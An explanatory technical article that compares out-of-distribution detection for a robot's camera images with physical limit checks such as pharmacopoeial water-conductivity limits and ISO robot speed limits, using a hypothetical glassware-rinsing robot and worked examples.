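# Out-of-distribution detection for camera inputs in robot learning, compared with physical limit checks

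## What does it mean for a camera image to be outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning system comes from a different source than its training inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, dates the term to 2017. Most research has been on programs that sort photographs into categories. In robotics, a robot that has learned from examples may move unpredictably when its camera shows something unlike them, so engineers would like an alarm that stops the robot or calls a person.

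Machines have long used a simpler alarm, the limit check, which tests whether a physical quantity, such as a temperature or the conductivity of a liquid, lies within a range that an engineer set in advance. An out-of-distribution detector for images also compares a number with a threshold. But conductivity has a unit and a known physical meaning, and nobody has a comparable quantity for how much an image differs from the training images.

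### A robot and its training images

A hypothetical robot arm rinses laboratory glassware. It lifts a beaker or flask from a rack, holds it under a jet of purified water and sets it down to dry. A camera on its wrist films the work, and a probe in the rinse line measures the water's electrical conductivity, which indicates how much salt or detergent is dissolved in it.

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and other inputs into movements. It is learned from demonstrations rather than written by hand. To record a demonstration, a technician steers the arm through the task by remote control while a computer saves the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy until its output for a recorded image is close to what the technician did. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that about 50 demonstrations can be enough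 to adapt a model to a new task.

The models in that survey's title (VLAs for short) are policies built on a model pretrained on web images and text. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "rinse the flask on the left", and outputs robot actions, usually a short sequence at a time. Small changes can still make these policies fail, despite the broad pretraining. Kadam and Parsa cite the simulated test suite LIBERO-Plus, where a different camera viewpoint or starting pose cut success rates from about 95% to under 30%. In another suite, two VLAs that had scored above 90% fell to 0% when the testers moved objects slightly from their training positions.

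Suppose the technician records 50 rinses of 40 seconds each at ten images a second, for a total of 20,000 images. Statisticians treat these as a sample from a probability distribution over all possible images, called the training distribution. It gives images of glass beakers under ceiling lights a high probability and images of a street at night almost none. An image is OOD if it comes from some other distribution.

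No one observes the training distribution, only the 20,000 files. If every demonstration took place on a bright morning, nothing in the files determines whether a cloudy afternoon belongs to the distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude that only the training images are unambiguously inside it. They brightened a set of photographs in steps and ran an image classifier on each version. It labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose to 2, 3 and 4. The pictures don't obviously leave the distribution at any one of these steps.

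A complete description of the training distribution would still not settle the status of a single image, because two distributions can produce the same picture. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, treat the problem as a choice between two sources. Write p_in(x) for the probability density of image x under the training distribution, p_out(x) for its density under the other one, and α for the share of incoming images that come from the other one. Then

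P(OOD | x) = α · p_out(x) / [α · p_out(x) + (1 − α) · p_in(x)]

Engineers can try to estimate p_in from the training images, but those images can't tell them p_out, which covers whatever else might turn up in the laboratory, or α, which is how often it does. Zhang and Wischik show that several well-known detectors amount to a particular guess at p_out. Calling an image "outside" is therefore always an inference that rests partly on an assumption about what novel images will look like.

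Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, find no generally agreed definition of OOD, and Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings of it. Yang and colleagues define the relevant distribution according to the application, which is probably the best approach.

### Changes of appearance and changes of content

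If someone raises a blind and sunlight falls on the rack, the pixels change, but the glassware and the correct movement stay the same. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the right answer for each input does not. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists weather, lighting and sensor characteristics among its causes. If a plastic funnel turns up among the flasks, the content of the scene has changed, which is called semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so a funnel in sunlight is a shift along both.

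Knocking a camera out of position changes both how the scene looks and which movement is correct for a given image. The same objects appear from a slightly different viewpoint. A beaker in the middle of the picture is also no longer in front of the gripper, so the same image now requires a different movement. Sinha and colleagues use the term "concept shift" for this change in the relation between input and correct output.

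These definitions come from image classification, where every picture has a category label. Robot demonstrations have movements instead, so *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) uses a different scheme. A change is visual if the distribution of initial images changes, semantic if the written instruction changes, and behavioural if an expert would now act differently. Sunlight on the rack is a purely visual change, while a taller flask that the technician would grip lower down is both visual and behavioural. "Semantic" refers here to the instruction, not to the objects in view as it does in image classification.

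Both kinds of change come in degrees. A clear plastic beaker among the glass ones is near OOD because it closely resembles the training images, while a coil of cable in the basin is far OOD. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) notes that existing detectors tend to do worse on near cases. For changes in appearance, a slightly yellower lamp is a near case and a lens covered in steam is a far one. Some benchmarks define near and far more narrowly. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the training images only in content, and far-OOD images also differ obviously in style.

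Someone has to decide whether sunlight should trigger an alarm before calling any particular alarm false. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) takes the view that an ideal system keeps working when appearance changes and flags only changes of content. Yang and colleagues accept that for most image classification but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where a system may have to reject anything that deviates from its training conditions. For the glassware robot, an alarm at every raised blind is a nuisance if engineers have watched the robot rinse well in sunlight, but reasonable if nobody has tested this.

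### Rare, foreign, uncertain or about to fail

People often confuse four questions about an unusual wrist-camera image: whether such images are rare, whether this one comes from a different distribution from the training data, whether the policy is uncertain, and whether the rinse will fail. The answers can differ for the same image.

A flask lying on its side that appears in one demonstration out of fifty is rare, but it belongs to the training distribution. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model may do badly on such inputs even without a distribution shift, because the training data contain few of them. Conversely, if the laboratory sends only one size of beaker for a week, always in the middle of the rack, the distribution has changed even though every image is ordinary.

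Zhang and Wischik give a mathematical example. The training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new data come from one with the same mean but a very small standard deviation ε. The new data cluster where the training density is highest, so their average log-density under the training distribution is (1 − ε²)/2 higher than that of the training data. A test for rarity would therefore rate the new data as less unusual, on average, than the training data.

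A policy can be uncertain about what to do even when the image is familiar. For example, two beakers may stand equally close to the gripper, and in the demonstrations the technician sometimes took the left one and sometimes the right. A policy that reproduces this gives both movements similar probability. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors measure the wrong thing for this reason. Some measure how unsure a model is about which known answer applies. Others measure how far an input lies from the training data in the model's features, the numbers inside a neural network that summarise an input. Neither is the same as determining which distribution the input came from. They give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane shares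 the features that separate cats from dogs.

Whether the robot fails depends on the policy as well as the image. The arm may drop a wet flask of a kind it has handled hundreds of times, and it may rinse correctly in front of a new wall poster. Guérin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" for inputs on which a given model is wrong. Retraining a model on the same data can change its scope without changing the training distribution. Dario and colleagues, who study runway detection in images from landing aircraft, add a third boundary, the operating conditions for which engineers designed the system. For the rinsing robot, these might be "glass vessels up to one litre, under indoor light".

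Recent work on VLAs treats detecting a changed input and predicting failure as separate problems. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses one set of classifiers to detect changed inputs and a separate predictor to estimate the risk of failure. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests its monitor on kinds of visual change that were absent from the monitor's training, because a monitor tested only on familiar changes may seem to predict failure when it is only detecting the altered image.

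### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An image detector classifies an input as OOD or not using only camera images. It computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The table shows ten made-up images with scores from a made-up detector, where a higher score is a stronger sign that the image is OOD.

| Image from the wrist camera | Correct answer | Score |
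|---|---|---|
| Glass beaker, usual light | normal | 0.08 |
| Glass flask, usual light | normal | 0.12 |
| Beaker half hidden by the gripper | normal | 0.15 |
| Two flasks side by side | normal | 0.21 |
| Clear plastic beaker | OOD | 0.28 |
| Water drops on the lens | normal | 0.34 |
| Rack in direct sunlight | OOD | 0.41 |
| View from a knocked camera | OOD | 0.55 |
| Flask lying on its side | normal | 0.62 |
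| Coil of cable in the basin | OOD | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.50, three images raise an alarm: the knocked camera, the flask on its side and the cable. Two of them are OOD, out of four OOD images in total, so the detection rate is 50%. The other is one of the six normal images, so the false-alarm rate is about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 detects all four OOD images but doubles the false-alarm rate to 33%. Raising it to 0.70 removes the false alarms but detects only the cable.

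AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, although a working robot uses only one. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) interpret AUROC as the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher score than a random normal one. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the OOD image has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

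Papers differ in what a high score means and in which images they call positive. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), the score measures similarity to the training observations, so the robot proceeds when the score is high and asks a person for guidance when it is low. Yang and colleagues count normal images as positives, so a false positive is a missed OOD image rather than a false alarm.

### What a robot adds to the problem

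Standard tests of image classifiers assume that the test images are independent of one another, but a robot's successive images are usually similar. If the sun is on the rack when a rinse begins, all 400 frames of that rinse may show a sunlit rack. Sinha and colleagues describe the same effect in a self-driving car. Its vision model is trained on shuffled images from many trips in all weathers, but on a given trip it receives images of only one kind of weather. The images from any one trip therefore differ from the training mix even when nothing is wrong. A detector that misses one sunlit frame will also probably miss the next several hundred, so those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to 400.

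The robot's own movements can also make images OOD, even when the lamps and glassware haven't changed. In the demonstrations, the technician always brought the gripper down centred over the beaker. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left when the policy is controlling it, the wrist camera moves with it, and the next image shows the beaker from an angle that no demonstration contains. The policy's next movement is then likely to be worse.

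*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a policy's errors accumulate. If a policy errs with probability ε per step on the images an expert would encounter, independent errors over T steps would add up to about Tε. Because each error can lead to unfamiliar images, the expected number can reach the order of T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 400, the independent errors would total 0.4, while the worst-case bound is 160. To reduce this growth, Ross and colleagues propose running the policy, having the expert supply the right action for each situation it reaches, and retraining on the old and new data together. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as arm movements, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even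 if the physical system is stable, though expert data with good coverage avoid this.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge the reliability of the whole robot, not just the learned model. Their example is a delivery drone, for which missing an unfamiliar bird far away matters less than missing a nearby tree. The robot must also respond safely to an alarm. A drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable must not land on a busy road, and an arm that stops must not drop the flask. The robot may also have sensors that the learned model does not use, which can help judge whether the model is still reliable. On the glassware robot, the conductivity probe could do this, since its reading depends on the water and not on the light.

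## How does a physical limit check such as a conductivity limit work?

Drug manufacturers measure the conductivity of their purified water to check whether it contains too much dissolved salt. *Water Conductivity*, chapter 645 of the quality standards that the United States Pharmacopeia (USP) publishes for medicines, describes the procedure. A probe in the rinse line of a robot that rinses glassware would work the same way, though the robot need not meet a pharmaceutical standard.

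### What the probe measures

A simple conductivity probe has two electrodes a fixed distance apart. The instrument applies an alternating voltage, measures the current and calculates the resistance R of the water between them. The voltage alternates so that ions, the charged particles that carry the current, don't collect on the electrodes, as USP's *Conductivity of Solutions* (2015) explains. Resistance also depends on the size and spacing of the electrodes. The instrument corrects for this with the cell constant θ, which is the distance between the electrodes divided by their area:

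κ = θ / R

Here κ is the conductivity, usually given in microsiemens per centimetre (µS/cm). With a cell constant of 0.10 cm⁻¹ and a resistance of 50,000 ohms, κ is 2.0 µS/cm.

Each kind of ion adds to the conductivity in proportion to its concentration:

κ = 1000 · Σ Cᵢλᵢ

Cᵢ is the concentration of ion i in moles per litre, λᵢ is its molar conductance in S·cm²/mol (how well a mole of it conducts), and κ is the conductivity in µS/cm. A chemist can therefore calculate how much adding salt to pure water will raise the reading. They can't work out which ions are present, or their concentrations, from the reading alone, because many mixtures of ions give the same total.

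Pure water also conducts a little, because some of its molecules split into ions and carbon dioxide from the air forms more ions. USP calls this background conductivity "very predictable", so a limit can allow for it.

### The three stages of the test

Stage 1 can take place in the pipe while the water is flowing. The instrument measures temperature and conductivity together, because warm water conducts better than cold. In USP's 38th edition, the limit rises from 0.6 µS/cm at 0 °C to 3.1 µS/cm at 100 °C, in steps of five degrees. For a temperature between two steps, the tester uses the limit for the lower one, which is stricter. For example, water at 23 °C with a conductivity of 1.4 µS/cm exceeds the limit, because the tester uses the 20 °C limit of 1.1 µS/cm.

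Water that exceeds the stage 1 limit has not yet failed. In stage 2, a technician takes a sample, keeps it within one degree of 25 °C and stirs it vigorously so that it absorbs carbon dioxide from the air. Once the reading changes by less than 0.1 µS/cm in five minutes, the technician compares it with a limit of 2.1 µS/cm. The stage 1 limit at the same temperature is only 1.3 µS/cm, and the stage 2 limit is presumably higher to allow for the carbon dioxide. A sample that settles at 2.3 µS/cm exceeds both limits.

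Stage 3 accounts for acidity, because hydrogen ions conduct much better than most other ions. Within about five minutes, the technician adds a little potassium chloride solution and measures the pH. The salt is needed only because pH readings are unstable in nearly pure water, according to USP's *FAQs* (2023). The test still uses the earlier conductivity reading of 2.3 µS/cm. The limit is 4.7 µS/cm at pH 5.0, falls to 2.1 at pH 6.6 and rises again to 4.6 at pH 7.0. If the sample's pH is 5.7, the limit is 2.5 and the sample passes. It would fail if its conductivity were above the limit for its pH, or if its pH were outside the range from 5.0 to 7.0.

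The stage 2 limit of 2.1 is also the lowest conductivity limit in the pH table. A sample at or below 2.1 therefore meets the limit for every pH in the table, so nobody has to measure its pH.

The European Pharmacopoeia's *Water, purified* has the same pH table. *製薬用水の品質管理* ("Quality control of water for pharmaceutical use"), from Japan's medicines regulator, the PMDA, uses the same temperature table and 2.1 limit but has no pH stage, so the sample at 2.3 would pass in the United States and fail in Japan.

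### Where the limits come from

USP set these limits by modelling the conductivity of water containing 0.47 parts per million of chloride or 0.3 parts per million of ammonium, together with the ions needed to balance their charge. It did not base them on the usual range of readings from good water.

Textbook values are enough to reproduce the limit for pH 5.0. A chloride content of 0.47 parts per million is 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ moles per litre, and a pH of 5.0 means 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ moles of hydrogen ions per litre. Positive and negative charges must balance, so sodium makes up the remaining 0.33 × 10⁻⁵. The molar conductances at 25 °C are about 350 for hydrogen ions, 76 for chloride and 50 for sodium. This gives

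κ = 1000 × (1.00 × 350 + 1.33 × 76 + 0.33 × 50) × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 4.7 µS/cm

which is the value in USP's table.

The 0.47 was the theoretical endpoint of a chemical test for chloride that USP required up to its 22nd edition. Chemistry determines how much conductivity a given amount of salt produces, but people decided how much salt to accept, in this case by keeping the figure from the older test. Limits can also reflect practical considerations, such as the measurement method and the ions that a container can reasonably be expected to release. USP says it took both into account in allowing 25 µS/cm for sterile water in containers of up to 10 mL and 5 µS/cm in larger ones.

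The chemistry is understood well enough that one conductivity measurement can replace several tests. USP dropped its heavy-metals test for these waters in 1996 and its pH test in 1998. It explains in the *FAQs* that water that passes the conductivity test can't fall outside the old pH range. Such water can't fail the heavy-metals test either, if the purification system starts with water that meets a recognised drinking-water standard. That condition rules out most contaminants that might otherwise be in the water, but nobody can draw up a comparable list of what might appear in front of a robot's camera.

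Past readings can inform the warning levels that factories set for themselves. The PMDA requires each site to choose its own alert and action levels for conductivity and organic carbon. The official limit for organic carbon is 500 parts per billion, and the PMDA recommends acting at 300 when the instrument is in the pipe. For microbes, USP advises basing the levels on the water system's normal trend. An alert level set this way resembles an OOD detector, since it signals a departure from what is usual at one site rather than a known harm. The microbial alert level still has a fixed ceiling, which for purified water is 100 colony-forming units (roughly, living microbes) per millilitre.

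### Calibrating the instrument

Engineers can check how far off a conductivity reading is. To check the cell constant, they put the probe in a solution of known conductivity. The result must be within 2% of the certified value. To check the electronics, they replace the electrodes with a precision resistor that is accurate to 0.1% and traceable to a national standard. With the 50,000-ohm resistor and the cell constant from the earlier example, the instrument should show 2.0 µS/cm, and USP accepts anything from 1.9 to 2.1. The thermometer must be accurate to within 2 °C.

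Many instruments automatically convert their readings to the value expected at 25 °C. USP requires testers to switch this function off for stage 1, because the conversion may not be accurate for every type of water and impurity.

These tolerances affect how far to trust a reading near the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.1 µS/cm and the instrument shows 1.0. A 2% error in the cell constant is 0.02, and the electronics may add another 0.1, so the true value could be as high as 1.12. To rule that out, an engineer can set the alarm at 0.95. This example ignores error in the temperature, which could change the limit itself.

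USP also recommends comparing the whole system with a second, calibrated instrument in the same water. The two readings should agree to within 5%, or another difference that suits the use of the water. An earlier edition of USP's *Water Conductivity* allowed 20%. In Europe, according to GMP Compliance's *Changes to the 'Water Monographs' in the European Pharmacopoeia*, a revision in force since July 2026 specifies that the permitted calibration error is relative to the reference solution's expected value, not its measured value. USP may change its own chapter too, since the programme for its August 2026 course, *Pharmaceutical Waters (Live Webcast)*, included proposed changes to it.

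Calibration doesn't take much of anyone's time. Modern probes are stable, and USP gives intervals of 6 to 12 months.

### Speed, position and force limits on a robot arm

Engineers also apply limit checks to a robot's movements. Sensors measure the joint angles, and the controller uses these and the arm's dimensions to calculate the gripper's position and speed. Many arms also estimate contact force from motor currents or measure it with torque sensors. Like conductivity, these quantities have units, and a technician can check them with a measuring instrument.

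Suppose the glassware robot's policy commands the gripper to move 20 mm in 0.05 seconds, which is 400 mm per second. If the limit is 250 mm per second, the controller can slow or stop the arm. The check only compares the commanded speed with the limit, so it works the same way whether the cause is an unfamiliar image or a programming error.

The 250 mm per second limit comes from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. In *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article on the main changes, standards-committee member Matthias Umbreit writes that every robot application must have a reduced-speed function with a limit no higher than 250 mm per second.

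ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, including speed monitoring, limits on stopping time and distance, and mechanical or software limits on motion. Stopping distance matters because an arm can't halt instantly. An arm moving at 250 mm per second that slows evenly to rest in 0.2 seconds travels another 25 mm, so a position limit meant to keep the gripper away from the edge of a sink must take effect at least 25 mm before the edge.

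Part 2 of the standard covers the complete installation and limits the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person. The force limits mostly concern broad or padded surfaces, while the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. The standard also distinguishes between clamping a person's hand and pushing their arm aside, since only the pushed arm can move away.

A speed limit is useless if the circuit that enforces it has failed. The standard therefore assigns each safety function a default performance level, a grade of reliability from a (lowest) to e (highest). Umbreit's article gives these examples:

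| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stop all hazardous machine functions | c |
| Protective stop | Stop the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | d |
| Reduced speed | Keep speed at or below the set limit, at most 250 mm/s | d |

The grades come from another standard, ISO 13849-1. Level d means that the average probability of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour (a million hours is about 114 years of continuous operation). The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for safety functions in general, and a design in which no single fault disables the function. The new edition sets a default level for each function, and a designer may choose a different level after a more extensive risk assessment. Level b is usually enough for a new class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard.

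The European Union listed the 2025 edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow it are now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements it covers.

Engineers can estimate such failure rates because they have reliability data for the sensors, relays and processors involved. But the performance level describes only how dependably a function operates, not whether 250 mm per second is slow enough for a particular task.

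### Faults, misplaced probes and undetected hazards

Some faults in a conductivity probe make dirty water look clean. An air bubble between the electrodes raises the resistance, and since κ = θ / R, the reading falls. A broken cable has a nearly infinite resistance, so the instrument shows a conductivity close to zero. A check with only an upper limit of 1.1 µS/cm would pass that reading. Engineers can add a lower limit, because even perfectly pure water has a conductivity of about 0.055 µS/cm at 25 °C. A lower reading at that temperature must be a fault, though detecting it requires an instrument with a finer resolution than the 0.1 µS/cm that USP requires.

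Deposits that build up on the electrodes can also change the effective cell constant, and a poorly flushed probe may carry over traces of a more concentrated solution. Some probes give distorted readings when installed near a pipe wall.

An engineer may discover a fault in the instrument only at the next calibration. USP discusses this problem for organic-carbon instruments. If one fails its periodic test, every result since the last successful test is in doubt, but even a 50% error would make little difference if the readings were far below the limit. The same reasoning applies to conductivity.

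A conductivity check can also raise false alarms. Water stored in glass slowly dissolves sodium silicate, which raises its conductivity, and fingerprints or traces of soap can contaminate a sample. The reading may then be accurate for the sample but not for the water in the pipe. USP therefore requires the measuring point to reflect the quality of the water used. On the glassware robot, a probe upstream of the jet measures only the water supply, so checking whether detergent is still coming off the glass requires a probe downstream of it.

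A limit can also be wrong for its purpose. USP's limit of 1.1 µS/cm at 20 °C is suitable for checking purified water before use. If an engineer applied the same limit to water running off a dirty beaker, the alarm would sound at the start of almost every rinse.

A physical limit check misses hazards that don't change the measured quantity, even when the limit is well chosen and the instrument works. Sugar and alcohol dissolve without forming many ions, so they hardly affect conductivity. The PMDA therefore uses conductivity as a rough measure of inorganic salts and a separate carbon test for organic substances. Detecting microbes requires another test. Soap is very conductive, but many laboratory detergents are non-ionic, so their residues could remain on a flask while the conductivity reading matches that of clean water.

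Force limits have a similar gap. A push of 50 newtons through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres produces a pressure of 5 newtons per square centimetre. If the gripper is holding a broken flask and the same push acts through a glass edge of 0.1 square centimetres, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre. The force sensor gives the same reading in both cases. Engineers can allow for broken glass when they set the force limit, but only if they anticipate it.

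The glassware robot could get its best conductivity reading when the rinse water misses the beaker. If the arm holds a dirty beaker beside the jet, the water runs straight into the drain. A probe there then measures pure water, well within the limit, while the beaker stays dirty.

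## Why can a limit check not simply be applied to images?

When the arm holds a dirty beaker beside the jet, the conductivity reading is good, but the wrist camera's picture clearly shows the mistake. Engineers would therefore like to apply a limit check to the picture, as they do to the water. A digital picture is a list of numbers, so they could try this in three ways, but each fails for a different reason. They could give each number its own range, draw a boundary around the training images as a whole, or limit how improbable an image may be.

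### A range for every pixel

For a single quantity, past readings can supply a range. USP derived its conductivity limits from chemistry, but suppose an engineer knew no chemistry and took the lowest and highest of n readings of good water as the limits. To find how often a new reading of good water would fall outside them, put it among the old ones and sort all n + 1 by size. If the readings are independent, come from the same continuous distribution and are all different, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the order. It lies outside the old range only if it comes first or last, so on average the share of normal readings that the range misses is

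2 / (n + 1)

With 9 readings this is 20%, and with 10,000 it is 0.02%. The result holds for a distribution of any shape, so the engineer needs to know almost nothing about the water.

Many vision networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which makes 150,528 values per image. Suppose the engineer shrinks 10,000 of the robot's 20,000 training images to this size and records the lowest and highest number for each value. A new normal image leaves any particular range about 0.02% of the time. Adding this up over all the values gives

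150,528 × 2 / 10,001 ≈ 30

This sum is an upper bound on the probability that at least one value is out of range. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 30 is uninformative.

The same sum is roughly the average number of out-of-range values in a normal image. The share of images that raise an alarm depends on how those values are spread across images. If all the values in an image went out of range together, 0.02% of images would raise an alarm. If they varied independently, almost every image would raise one, because the chance of an image having no out-of-range values would be e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so the real alarm rate is somewhere between these extremes, but it can't be determined from this calculation.

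Collecting enough data to lower the bound to 1% is unrealistic, because it would take about 30 million independent images. Successive frames of one rinse are too similar to count as independent, so each 40-second rinse provides one image, and the robot would have to work without a break for 38 years.

The check also accepts images that it should reject. If each of an image's 150,528 values is copied from the same position in a training image, chosen at random separately for each value, the image falls inside every range. With a wrist camera that moves around, however, it would look much like random noise. The problem gets worse as the training set grows, because the ranges can only widen. Glints on wet glass and shadows from the gripper extend them towards white and black. Once every pixel has been fully black in one training image and fully white in another, the check accepts any image.

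### A boundary around the training images

Checking each value against its own range does not test how the values combine. An image can instead be treated as one point in a space with 150,528 axes, one for each value. The ranges form a box in that space, and much of the box is far from any training image. The convex hull of the training images is a tighter boundary. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the region of normal inputs is convex, every point inside the hull of a set of normal examples must also be normal.

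*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies when an algorithm can learn such a boundary from normal examples alone. It defines OOD detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, can with high probability bring its error rate arbitrarily close to the lowest possible one. One case assumes that normal and OOD inputs occupy separate regions and that the normal region is convex. On a line, a convex region is an interval, and the range from the lowest example to the highest is a good enough estimate of it. This range never contains an OOD input, and the share of normal inputs it misses shrinks as 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples. The paper proves that in two or more dimensions, no algorithm succeeds in every such case.

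For example, suppose 99% of normal inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc, spread evenly around it, and the other 1% lie inside. The hull of 1,000 points on the edge is a polygon with 1,000 corners. If the corners are evenly spaced, the polygon covers all but 0.0007% of the disc's area. But it meets the circle only at the corners, and a new input on the edge will almost never land exactly on one. A check that accepts only inputs within the polygon therefore rejects 99% of normal inputs, and would still do so with a million examples.

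Drawing the whole circle would solve this particular case, but we can't tell from the examples whether it is safe. The normal region might instead be the disc with a thin slice cut off between two neighbouring examples, with all the OOD inputs in that slice. An algorithm that fills in the gaps could then accept every OOD input, while one that leaves them open would reject normal inputs if the normal region were the whole disc. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in all these cases, where α is again the share of OOD inputs. If one input in ten is OOD, this bound is 9%, compared with an error of 10% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

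If we also assume that normal inputs have a continuous distribution, the probability that one falls on a line or curve with no area is zero. The hull then misses a smaller and smaller share of normal inputs as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability because the number of examples required depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can state it in advance.

To see why, suppose the 99% is spread over a narrow ring at the edge of the disc instead of the circle itself. If the ring's width is a ten-thousandth of the disc's radius, a polygon with 1,000 evenly spaced corners on the outer edge misses about 3% of the ring. If the ring is ten thousand times thinner, the polygon needs 100,000 corners to miss the same share. An engineer who doesn't know the ring's width therefore can't tell when to stop collecting data.

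The problem is worse for training images than for points on a disc, because their hull can have no volume. Just as three points in a room form a flat triangle, 10,000 images span at most 9,999 of the 150,528 dimensions. The hull can have volume only if there are at least 150,529 images. With 10,000, camera noise alone is enough to put almost any new image outside it.

The set of normal images isn't convex either. If one picture shows a beaker only on the left of the rack and another shows a beaker only on the right, the point halfway between them is a double exposure with two half-transparent beakers. The convex hull of the normal images includes this double exposure, although no camera in the laboratory would produce it.

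A boundary can instead consist of balls, one around each training image. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works if OOD inputs are always at least some known distance τ from normal ones. If the normal region also has a known maximum diameter R, they can say in advance how many examples are enough. That number depends on how many small cubes it takes to fill the region, which they bound by (2√d · R/τ)^d in d dimensions. With 150,528 dimensions and R twice as large as τ, the bound has about 480,000 digits. Far fewer examples might be enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover a dataset of 20,000 images.

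It is also doubtful that OOD images are far from the training images when distance is measured in pixel values. Suppose a passing cloud raises each of an image's 150,528 values by 20. The image moves a distance of 20 × √150,528, or about 7,800. Replacing a glass beaker with a clear plastic one might change the 4,800 values in a 40 × 40 pixel patch by 30 each, which moves the image only 30 × √4,800, or about 2,100. A ball around the original image that is large enough to include the brighter image therefore also includes the one with the plastic beaker.

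### A threshold on probability density

Another way to reduce an image to one number is to estimate its probability density under the training distribution. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it is high where training images are concentrated. The engineer fits a model to the training images, computes the density of each new image and raises an alarm when it is too low. This looks much like a limit check on conductivity, except that the limit applies to the image's density.

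In a space with many dimensions, the densest place may contain no samples. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 150,528 dimensions, for example, each value varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A sample's squared distance from the centre, where the density is highest, is the sum of 150,528 squares, each of which averages 1. The distance is therefore close to √150,528, or 388, and more than 99% of samples lie between 386 and 390 from the centre.

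The density is nevertheless highest at the centre. At distance r it is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is greater at the centre than at a distance of 388 by a factor with more than 32,000 digits. Samples don't land near the centre because all 150,528 values would have to be close to 0 at once, and the chance that even a single value is within 0.1 of 0 is only 8%. The shell at a distance of 388 holds practically all the probability because its far greater volume outweighs its lower density.

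A threshold that rejects low densities would accept the centre of a Gaussian as the most normal point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a Gaussian centred on a flat grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but none of the samples drawn from the Gaussian resembles it. On the glassware robot, a lens covered in steam might produce an image close to flat grey.

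Real images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so in the late 2010s researchers hoped that neural networks could learn a better density model. The same group had tested this a year earlier in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018). They trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow converts an image into a set of numbers by reversible steps, so it can compute the image's density exactly. The group then gave Glow pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

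They report density in bits per dimension, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to store each value using a code based on the model. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

| Images given to the CIFAR-10 model | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs from the training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs kept out of training | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Flat grey image | 0.589 |
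| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigns a higher probability density to images of house numbers than to new photographs from CIFAR-10, the dataset it was trained on. The difference per value is small, but it multiplies across the 3,072 values in each image, so a typical house-number image has a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical new photograph. Any threshold low enough to accept most of the photographs also accepts the house numbers and the grey image, though random noise is easy to reject.

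Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other types of density model and in the averaged densities of five separately trained copies of Glow. It also appeared with other pairs of image collections, such as when a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers gives lower densities to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

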